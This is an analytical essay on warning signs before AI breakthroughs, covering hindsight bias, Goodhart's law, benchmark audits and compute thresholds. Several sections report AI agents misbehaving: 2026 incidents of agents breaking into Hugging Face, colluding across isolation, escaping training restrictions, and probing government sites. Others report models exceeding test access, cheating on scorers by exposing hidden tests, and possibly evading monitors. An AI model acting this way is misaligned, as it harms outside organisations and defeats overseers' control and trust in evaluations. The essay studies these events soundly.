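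### Signals and noise before Pearl Harbor

In 1941 American codebreakers could read Japan's diplomatic messages, yet the attack on Pearl Harbor that December surprised the US government. According to Wohlstetter's 1962 history *Pearl Harbor*, several government agencies each held part of the evidence, but nobody at the centre had put it all together. Bureaucracy delayed some of it, and secrecy kept some from people who could have used it. Other evidence was lost among signs that Japan would instead advance southward or into Siberia.

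In a famous message of September 1941, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu where in the harbour American warships were berthed. After the attack, the message looked like part of a bombing plan. But Tokyo was also collecting reports on ships at Manila, Panama and the American west coast, though in less detail. Suppose Tokyo had a 90% chance of sending such a request if it meant to attack Hawaii and a 60% chance if it was only tracking the fleet. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, and an analyst who had given an attack on Hawaii a 5% chance should have raised that to about 7%.

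The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in the book's foreword that the danger lay in "a poverty of expectations", a preoccupation with familiar dangers rather than likely ones. In a longer extract quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), he adds that people often can't rise to an occasion until they are sure it is one, "which is usually too late". Analysts can treat this as a choice between warning now and waiting for better evidence, as *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* does in its model of a crisis like Pearl Harbor. Waiting makes the warning more reliable but leaves less time to respond.

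### What knowing the outcome does to judgement

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect of hindsight in a 1975 paper, which a medical journal reprinted in 2003 as *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Students in Israel read a description, about 150 words long, of an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They saw four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the description. Four other groups each read an added sentence that presented a different outcome as the true one, so three of the four read something false. Everyone then estimated the probability of each outcome based on the passage.

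Students who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who had read that Britain won gave it 57.2%. The average for a Gurkha victory rose from 21.3% to 38.4% among students who had read that the Gurkhas won. Fischhoff ran six such tests with four different events. On average, students who believed an outcome had happened gave it roughly double the odds, as if they had seen an extra piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.

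Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. One fact in the passage was that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. In one class, students who believed Britain had won rated its relevance 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 for those who believed the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 for those who had read no outcome. Someone compiling an indicator list from past cases makes the same kind of judgment, and could easily include an item like this one only because they know who won.

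Learning how one war ended can reasonably change a forecast of the next one, so people who know an outcome are not necessarily mistaken when they give it a higher probability. Fischhoff therefore told one class to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and another to guess the answers of students who didn't know it.

| What the students had to do | Outcomes rated likelier by those who had read them | Average rise |
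|---|---|---|
| Estimate the probabilities | 24 of 24 | 10.8 points |
| Answer as if they didn't know the outcome | 13 of 16 | 9.2 points |
| Guess what others who didn't know had answered | 14 of 16 | 8.7 points |

People who know an outcome find it hard to ignore when they judge how likely it had seemed beforehand. They also misremember their own forecasts. In early 1972 Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various events were during President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they thought had happened. Forecasters can't reliably reconstruct a probability they didn't write down at the time.

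Researchers have since published more than 800 papers on hindsight bias, according to *Hindsight Bias* (2012), and have found it in labour disputes, medical diagnoses and reactions to terrorist attacks. Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's original experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success, in which 890 participants showed a bias of 0.60 standard deviations, and two failures. One failure, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between judgements made with and without knowledge of the outcome. The pooled effect across all comparisons was only 0.12. The two failures may share some data, since their results are described in almost identical words. The bias is probably real, but its size in any particular case is uncertain.

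### Why failures recur

People who think a past failure was easy to avoid will try to prevent the next one by reorganising. The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that reorganisation cannot eliminate intelligence failures, because the evidence is ambiguous and reforms decay with time. He placed most of the blame on leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates. Kitchens, in *Crisis and Intelligence*, quotes his judgement that the people who collect raw information seldom make the crucial mistakes. Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, calls it a paradox that major failures are inevitable even though accurate signals always exist beforehand.

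In 1973, the Israeli command thought an attack more likely in May than in October, when Egypt and Syria did attack. The chief of staff, David Elazar, had been wrong in May, and he told colleagues that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. In October he was right but couldn't persuade them. Studies of tornado warnings disagree about whether false alarms make the public less likely to respond, but Elazar's case shows that even one can damage an adviser's credibility.

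Always denying danger is a safer way to keep a good reputation than warning of it. Betts cites an old joke about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every year that war was coming, and boasted of being wrong only twice. He was right in 46 of 48 years, or 96% of the time, but failed to warn of either world war.

Betts's argument shows that agencies can't eliminate failures, but they could still make them less frequent or less damaging. Wohlstetter similarly concluded, in a passage Fischhoff quotes, that since "no magic will provide certainty, our plans must work without it".

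### Will there be a fire alarm for AGI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied some of these ideas to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. The essay begins with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out questionnaires. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. Five of the eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. A student sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time.

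Yudkowsky's explanation is that people don't want to look frightened, so they stay calm and watch the others, who are doing the same. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. He argued that no event would serve as a fire alarm for AGI, because people could always dispute the meaning of any sign short of AGI itself.

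He argued that inventors themselves have misjudged how close they were, and that people outside the leading project know even less. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he produced one. Outsiders know less because the date of a breakthrough depends on the best-informed researchers, while everyone else judges by how hard the problem seems to them.

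Yudkowsky also doubted that experts who called AGI distant had any model of progress. When he asked a panel of them to name the least impressive feat that AI certainly wouldn't manage within two years, he got silence and then two hesitant answers. He also cited a survey of 352 researchers. Those asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance within 121 years, while a randomly chosen group asked about every *task* gave a 50% chance within 44 years.

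Readers objected to the survey evidence because of the order of the questions. The researchers who were asked about occupations first gave dates for four specific jobs, then for the job they expected to be automated last, and finally for all jobs. Somebody who has just given a late date for one job will feel obliged to give a later one for all of them. The gap still shows that the forecasts were unstable, but the question order makes it weaker evidence that respondents were saying what was socially acceptable.

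The forecasting errors of Wright and Fermi are also a selected sample, so they can't show how often such forecasts fail. In a MetaFilter discussion of Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), a commenter said that AI had the opposite history and had been "ten years away" for longer than the commenter had been alive. Yudkowsky acknowledged that people had also said "fifty years" when that was right, but argued that the forecasters would have felt the same in both cases.

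Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, made the more fundamental objection that even real fire alarms seldom work as Yudkowsky described (Grace 2021). In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, participants sitting with actors stayed put while a fire alarm rang. Ten people died in a Woolworths fire in 1979 after diners had been reluctant to leave the restaurant. Grace argued that people usually escape danger without a single decisive moment, as evidence accumulates, discussion spreads, and a few people accept the embarrassment of speaking first. She acknowledged that fear of embarrassment slows this process and looked for ways to reduce that fear.

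Events have partly supported both Grace and Yudkowsky. Worry about AI became respectable in 2023, after ChatGPT, when hundreds of researchers and the heads of leading laboratories signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. No agreed milestone had triggered this change, which fits Grace's account. But experts still disagree about how close AGI is, as Yudkowsky expected, even though AI has passed many proposed milestones. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists chess, Go and the Turing test among the feats that people once expected to signal AGI. *Warning shots* points out that large advances now come month by month and look from a distance like steady progress, which may make individual milestones harder for the public to notice.

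Some people now think there was a warning and the rest of the world missed it. A commenter on *Metaculus predicts weak AGI in 2 years and AGI in 10* placed it "in hindsight" at DeepMind in 2017 or perhaps at OpenAI in 2020. Another commenter on the same post predicted no AGI within ten years and a bubble like the dot-com boom. Both were looking at the same evidence, but only the first chose which events counted as warnings after deciding what those events had signalled.

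### Testing signals without hindsight

To test a past signal fairly, researchers must use only documents dated before the event, which excludes memoirs, interviews and most histories. They must also count similar signals that led nowhere, because otherwise they can't estimate a false-alarm rate.

The second rule is much harder to follow because most failures, unlike successes, have no written history. Anyone who studies six famous breakthroughs has also chosen them by their outcome. Studying them can show which signals were visible beforehand and how people interpreted them, but not how often such signals correctly predict a breakthrough.

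### What came before six breakthroughs

In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built in Toronto, won a contest to recognise objects in photographs. The right answer was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The winning error rate had fallen by only 2.4 percentage points the year before. But in August 2011 a Swiss group had used similar networks to recognise traffic signs more accurately than people, and Microsoft researchers had cut errors in transcribing telephone calls from 27.4% to 18.5%.

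Hinton and Yann LeCun, another neural-network pioneer, read the signs correctly, but most computer vision specialists did not. In 2012 LeCun complained to the field's main conference about reviewers who dismissed neural networks. The sceptics had good reason for doubt, because LeCun's networks were reading millions of bank cheques a day in the late 1990s, yet for more than a decade that success did not carry over to ordinary photographs.

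AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best earlier programs, had guessed in 2014 that it might take ten years for a program to beat a top professional without a head start. That December, researchers from Toronto and Google published a network that predicted experts' moves 55% of the time and beat an older program in 97% of games without looking ahead. Some of those researchers worked on AlphaGo, and Facebook started its own Go project. In January 2016 DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion 5–0. Lee still expected to win by 5–0 or 4–1, perhaps because the published games were against a much weaker professional.

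Deep Blue's victory at chess in 1997 was a false alarm for AI in general, because its methods were specific to chess. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo was different, since its methods were fairly general, but conceded that nobody could know whether it meant AGI within ten years.

**Protein structures, 2018 to 2020.** Every two years, researchers compete to predict the shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences. On the hardest proteins, the best typical score had stayed at or below roughly 40 out of 100 for a decade. DeepMind's AlphaFold raised it to almost 60 in December 2018, and the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi wrote that month that the field had made about two contests' worth of progress in one. Another 19-point gain at each contest would have brought the score to 78 in 2020 and to a level comparable with laboratory measurements around 2022. A redesigned AlphaFold scored 87 on the hardest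 proteins in November 2020 and 92 across all proteins. The 2018 jump was an unusually clear signal, but even a reader who extrapolated from it would have expected success too late.

**GPT-3, 2020.** Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu reported in 2017 that the errors of neural networks fell predictably with more data. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a language model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, was proportional to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters. GPT-3, released that May, had 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as GPT-2. The formula predicts a loss about 30% lower than GPT-2's, provided there is enough data.

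The scaling law did not predict which abilities a lower loss would give the model. GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples in its instructions, and readers could barely distinguish its short news articles from human ones. In a 2016 survey, the median AI researcher had expected AI to write a good high-school essay in 2026. Most of the people who interpreted the curves correctly had produced them at OpenAI, which had accepted $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019 to pay for larger models.

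**Reasoning models, 2024 to early 2025.** OpenAI released o1-preview, which works through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 followed in January 2025. OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* had shown in May 2023 that rewarding each correct step in a solution improved results in mathematics. In July 2023 Noam Brown, who had built champion poker programs, joined OpenAI and said publicly that he wanted to generalize the methods that let game programs do better by thinking longer. That November, Reuters reported claims, which it could not verify, that an internal OpenAI project called Q* could solve school mathematics.

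Readers who took Q* seriously had to separate it from signals that drew far more attention. AutoGPT, which was meant to make a language model plan and carry out long tasks, had become one of the most popular projects on GitHub that spring but rarely finished anything useful. Even after o1-preview appeared, further progress surprised experts. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024, models solved under 2% of it, and the mathematician Terence Tao expected the problems to resist AI for several years at least. Six weeks later, OpenAI reported 25% for its unreleased o3. Epoch AI measured only about 10% for the version OpenAI eventually released, which was still several times the previous best.

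Sceptics could see the same progress as ordinary. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* calls the step from GPT-4 to o3-mini a "moderate improvement".

**Gold-medal mathematics, 2025.** In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's system had scored 28, one point short of gold, but had taken up to three days on some problems. In a 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster (a person with an outstanding forecasting record) put the chance of an AI winning gold by 2025 at 2.3%, and the median expert put it at 8.6%.

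The 2024 result should have raised those estimates a lot, but a later test gave a reason to lower them. Just before the announcements, the research group MathArena tested the best publicly available models on the same problems, and the top model scored about 13 points, too few for a bronze medal. This was the most recent evidence available to outsiders, and it was misleading because the companies' successful models were unreleased.

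| Breakthrough | Clearest public signal | Who read it correctly | What others expected | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, September 2012 | Neural networks excel at traffic signs and speech | Hinton, LeCun and their groups | Small yearly gains from older methods | 14 months |
| AlphaGo, March 2016 | A network predicts experts' Go moves | DeepMind; Facebook | About ten more years; a win for Lee | 15 months |
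| Protein structures, November 2020 | AlphaFold's jump in the 2018 contest | AlQuraishi, largely | Success around 2022 if the jump repeated | 23 months |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | The scaling-law paper | Its researchers | High-school essays in 2026 | 4 months |
| Reasoning models, September 2024 | *Let's Verify Step by Step* | Brown and others at OpenAI | Hard mathematics to resist for years | 15 months |
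| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | Silver-medal score in 2024 | Google DeepMind and OpenAI | 2.3% to 8.6% chance, as of 2022 | 12 months |

The median lead time is a little over 14 months. Picking the earliest document that fits can easily make any breakthrough look predictable. For example, counting from Baidu's 2017 paper would give GPT-3 a lead of 29 months, but that paper was about neural networks in general and contained nothing specific about what a large language model could do.

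### The agent incidents of summer 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

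Some of the intrusions by Claude models that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July dated back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). Evidence had been in Anthropic's records for about three months when another company's agents attacked Hugging Face, but, as before Pearl Harbor, nobody had connected the signs.

Earlier signs were public. In September 2024, OpenAI's system card for o1 described a security test that a misconfiguration had made impossible to complete as intended. The model gained access beyond the exercise to finish it. OpenAI called the behaviour benign and typical of ordinary troubleshooting, but also wrote that it showed key elements of power seeking. In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated on the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks, but in under 1%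 of attempts on METR's main set.

Most readers treated the first case as a faulty test and the second as a problem for people who measure AI. Both readings were reasonable, since neither model had harmed anyone outside the test. But METR concluded that the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. METR had described the same behaviour a year earlier in much less capable agents. In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology still listed no case of unauthorised resource acquisition, although o1's test was arguably one.

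The companies' inattention is easier to understand once we count the signals that led nowhere. Anthropic's tests led to unauthorised access only about once in 23,500 runs, so a reviewer who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing a case. But a company that makes 100,000 runs at that rate should expect about four. The rate itself was the warning sign, and nobody had published it before July.

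Investigators now describe the July incidents as predictable, yet similar ones followed. OpenAI paused some training in August. In September, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that agents had also probed US government websites over the summer. On 20 September, another agent got past the restrictions on a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. This recurrence fits Betts's argument. People agreed that something had gone wrong in July but disagreed about the cause, which is similar to what Yudkowsky meant by smoke that people can always argue about.

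### Which signals recurred

Three signals appeared repeatedly before the six breakthroughs: a strong result on a smaller version of the task, steady gains with scale, and concentrated investment. The table compares the breakthroughs with four well-known disappointments. "Yes" under scale means researchers had already published a regular relationship between resources and results. The "partly" entries are judgement calls.

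| Case | Strong result on a smaller version | Steady gains with scale | Concentrated investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Yes | Partly | No |
| AlphaGo | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Protein structures | Yes | No | Yes |
| GPT-3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning models | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Olympiad gold | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Machine translation, 1954* | Yes | No | Yes |
| *IBM's Watson in medicine, 2011* | Yes | No | Yes |
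| *Driverless cars, 2010s* | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| *Robot hand, 2019* | Yes | Partly | No |

In 1954 a computer translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English, and its developers predicted they would solve machine translation within three to five years. In 1966 a US government committee reported that machine translation was still slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators. IBM's Watson beat the best human players at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but a cancer centre in Texas shelved its Watson project after spending $62 million. General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis in 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. Driverless taxis did eventually carry passengers in several American cities, so forecasters of the 2010s were wrong mainly about the date. OpenAI's robot hand solved a Rubik's cube in 2019, but by 2021 the company had closed its robotics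 team.

All ten cases had a strong result on a smaller version, so this signal can't separate the breakthroughs from the disappointments, though it is still useful for ruling out tasks on which AI has shown nothing. Investment does little better. The researchers who built AlexNet, for example, used just two graphics chips made for video games. Only one signal, a published scaling relationship, had a clear "yes" among the breakthroughs and none among the disappointments. But that "yes" appeared in only two of the six breakthroughs, which could easily be chance in such a small, hand-picked sample.

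How much the later task differs from the early one may matter more. AlphaFold's 2018 result and Google DeepMind's 2024 silver medal came in the same contests as the later breakthroughs, and AlphaGo and GPT-3 were stronger versions of systems that already worked. Watson had to move from quiz questions to patients, and the self-driving car companies had to move from selected roads to ordinary traffic, where a rare mistake can kill somebody. This difference would also explain why success at reading cheques was a poor guide to progress on photographs for so long. But this pattern, too, was found in hindsight. To test it, researchers would have to list today's strong small-scale results, rate how much each differs from the larger task it might lead to, and compare the ratings with what has happened a few years later.

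Even someone who had read every signal correctly would have had little time to act. The clearest signals all came less than two years before the breakthroughs, and Clymer and colleagues estimate that most safety practices take longer than that to prepare.

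## When an indicator becomes a target

Once people trust an indicator, companies advertise their results on it, investors reward good results and governments write it into law, and this pressure can change what it measures. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed the problem in the 1970s, when central banks were setting money supply targets to control inflation. In *Goodhart's law* (2018) he recalls that each country chose the measure of money that had followed national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that central banks had chosen.

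Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that year that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a throwaway line and had only limited evidence for it. He names *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) as the best printed source for it. Marilyn Strathern's more famous 1997 version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a stronger claim because it leaves out "tend to".

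The psychologist Donald Campbell arrived at a similar law, that the more a social indicator guides decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures." He added that relying more on an indicator also further distorts the process it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples was a teaching experiment in Texarkana that paid contractors according to pupils' test gains. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test, so the scores stopped being a good measure of learning and the pupils missed part of their education.

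### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms that often occur together.

| Variant | Mechanism | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest scores also means choosing the luckiest | A company tests many versions of a model and publishes the best rating |
| Extremal | Pressure pushes the measure into a range where it no longer follows the goal | Near the top of a coding test, many of the remaining tasks reject correct answers |
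| Causal | Somebody raises the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal | A model learns to write longer answers because good answers tend to be long |
| Adversarial | Somebody with different aims manipulates the measure | A model steals the answers to a test |

In the regressional variant, the measure is the goal plus random error, so a very high score usually reflects both high ability and a lucky error. When ability and error follow bell curves of equal width, a model that scores 20 points above the mean is, on average, only 10 points above it in ability. Picking the top scorer is still sensible, but its score overstates its ability. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact measure can avoid this.

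Selecting for high scores can do much more harm if a measure's errors are usually small but occasionally enormous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when extreme errors are common enough relative to extreme values of the goal, a higher score among the top scorers goes with a *lower* value of the goal. Suppose nine models have abilities between 50 and 70 and score within 3 points of their abilities, while a tenth has an ability of 40 but has memorised enough answers to score 95. The model with the highest score is then the least able.

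The answer-length example comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Developers often train a model against a *reward model*, a program that predicts which answers people would prefer. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so the reward model may learn to favour length. If it does, training produces longer answers that are no better. The paper left adversarial manipulation out of its experiments because the models were too weak to attempt it, but warned that later ones might.

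### Choosing the best of 27

Chatbot Arena is a website where people type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings. A model rated 100 points above another is expected to win about 64% of the votes between them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the rating they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released its Llama 4 models.

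To measure the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance, but four other models ranked between the copies on the leaderboard. If Meta's 27 versions had been equally good and had similar margins of error, the highest rating would have been about 20 points too high on average, enough to raise an expected win rate from 50% to 53%.

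Singh and colleagues also simulated larger gains, but reported them inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Gains that large require versions that really differ in how much voters like them. A company that picks the favourite of such a group gets a more popular model, but the model may not have improved in any other way. When Singh and colleagues trained a model partly on Arena data, its win rate on an Arena-like test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

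According to The Decoder, Chatbot Arena's organisers disputed that entering several versions automatically gives an advantage. They argued that fresh votes after release quickly remove the selection bias. If a company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, they promised to mark the rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

That deals with luck but not with the incentive to keep submitting versions. The software developer Simon Willison objected that the organisers had not addressed this incentive, and that hiding the rejected scores also hides how well companies are doing at building useful models. Meta had gone further than choosing its favourite version. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, the organisers said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customised to please voters. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, as of September 2025,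 the leaderboard lists only generally available models.

### Two audits of coding tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bugs from public software projects. A model writes a fix from a description of the bug, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. That month, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that 59.4% of 138 audited problems, all ones that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve, had serious flaws. Many tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a particular function name.

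That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the test, so a perfect programmer who didn't know the hidden details might score only about 84%. Models could have learned those details, because the bugs and their fixes are public. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce an original fix, or exact wording from a problem, for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. A six-point gain on the 500-problem test is 30 problems, so late progress on SWE-bench Verified could have come largely from memorization.

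Flawed tests lower scores and memorised answers raise them, so nobody can tell whether the published figures were too high or too low. Either way, the figures no longer showed how fast models were improving.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a harder replacement, and the best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. If the other 70% are sound, a model that scores 80% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so lax that incomplete fixes pass. Models may have passed others by copying, since The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that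 some models took solutions from the projects' own records.

### A measurement that depends on how to score cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. On others, it inserted code into its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests.

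| How METR scores cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The choice of scoring rule can change the estimate by a factor of about 24. On METR's fastest published trend, a doubling every 89 days, that equals more than 13 months of progress.

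No rule for scoring cheating is clearly right. Counting it as failure underrates a model that could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success gives the model credit for a task it didn't solve. Leaving the attempts out removes several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model. The ability to find a flaw in the test is also a concern for anyone worried about hacking. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, but OpenAI had supplied those scores.

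METR took some comfort in how visible the misbehaviour was, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch something worse. It would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade the monitors. A falling number of incidents is therefore ambiguous, especially if developers train models to reduce it. Models can also recognise tests and behave differently in them.

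### Training compute as a legal threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 uses the same 10²⁶ threshold to define a frontier model.

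Lawmakers chose compute because a company can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. Compute had also tracked model capability fairly closely, it is hard to hide at large scale, and a high threshold spares universities and small firms. The EU's threshold was low enough to include GPT-4, by outside estimates, while the American one was above the compute used to train any model known at the time.

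*Distillation* weakens the link between compute and ability. A developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model gains much of the large one's skill with relatively little compute. Suppose a company spends 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP training a model for internal use, then distils it into one that takes 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is below both thresholds. The EU also counts compute spent on generating training data, but this adds little. At 10¹² FLOP per token, generating 100 billion tokens takes 10²³ FLOP, a fiftieth of the compute used to train the small model.

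Developers can also get better results by using more compute when the model answers. In December 2024 the organisation ARC Prize reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on its reasoning puzzles, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much compute per puzzle. The training compute was the same in both cases, so a threshold based on it doesn't reflect the difference.

The relationship changed because developers found better methods. Neither technique is a trick to avoid regulation, and there is little public sign that companies have shrunk training runs for that purpose. This is therefore closer to Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal variant than to the adversarial one. A company could still avoid some regulatory requirements by stopping a training run at 0.99 × 10²⁶ operations, just under the threshold.

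The EU's rule is less prone to this problem than California's because it uses compute only as a first filter. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, and a developer can argue that a model above it is not dangerous. California's law does not cover a developer whose models all stay below 10²⁶ operations, however capable they are.

### Moore's law and forecasts that attract money

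In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the rate to every two years. Sarma and colleagues describe how the observation became a plan when the American semiconductor industry used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps. The roadmaps helped firms, investors and governments coordinate spending years ahead. Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every firm knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the predicted rate.

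This is almost the reverse of Goodhart's experience, because pressure kept the regularity going for decades. The target was hard to fake because a firm could reach the next doubling only by making denser chips, which its customers wanted. A company can raise a benchmark score, by contrast, without making a more useful model. But the curve became poor evidence of how easy progress was. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues estimated in 2020 that each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, an increase that the number of components alone did not show.

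AI forecasts may work in a similar way. Announcing a date for an AI development can attract money and staff that make it happen sooner, and Sarma and colleagues point out that pessimistic forecasts may slow development. If investors put money into AI because METR's trend line is steep, the money buys compute that helps keep it steep. A year in which the line stays flat could also deter the investment that would have made it rise again.

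A forecaster should be careful about counting a rise in investment and a shift towards earlier forecasts as independent evidence, since either may have caused the other. It also helps to track the cost of each gain. If time horizons keep doubling only because companies spend five times as much for each doubling, the trend will last only as long as investors keep funding the increases.

### What the remedies cost

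Keeping test questions secret is the obvious way to stop models from memorising them. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on evaluators who hide part of their process. Outsiders can't check a secret test for errors, whereas the flaws in SWE-bench were found because people could inspect its problems. Secrecy also depends on who holds the questions. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote them learned of both only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score. Even an independent tester normally has to send its questions to a company's servers to test a closed model.

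Regularly replacing a benchmark's questions limits the damage from leaks but makes scores harder to compare. With 100 new questions a month, a model that can answer half of all such questions will typically score between 45% and 55%, so a real gain of 3 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. Keeping some old questions in each version makes comparison easier, but those are the questions most likely to leak.

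Several indicators are harder to game than one if they are unrelated. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro were related, since both took tasks from the history of software projects, and they failed for similar reasons. Using several indicators also weakens accountability, because when they disagree, a company can emphasise the most flattering one and a regulator can justify almost any decision. Deciding beforehand how to weigh them prevents this, but gives companies a single combined score to aim at.

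Audits find problems that the other remedies miss, but they are slow and expensive. SWE-bench Verified had been in use for 18 months before OpenAI published its audit, in which at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems. An audit also breaks the trend line, because it shows that the old scores did not mean what readers thought. The auditor's independence matters too, and OpenAI was judging a test on which its own models competed. METR examined GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions based on private information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change the conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

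A regulator could keep its threshold secret so that companies couldn't stop just short of it. But then nobody could tell whether the regulator had followed its own rule or quietly raised the threshold for a favoured company. Secrecy is also unsuitable for legal duties, because a company has to know whether a law applies to it. Publishing the threshold and inspecting a random tenth of the models below it would remove much of the incentive to stop just short, but would require more inspections. If a regulator does need a secret threshold, it could lodge a sealed copy with an outside auditor and publish it after two years, so that outsiders could check its past decisions.

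## Tying signposts to plans and decisions

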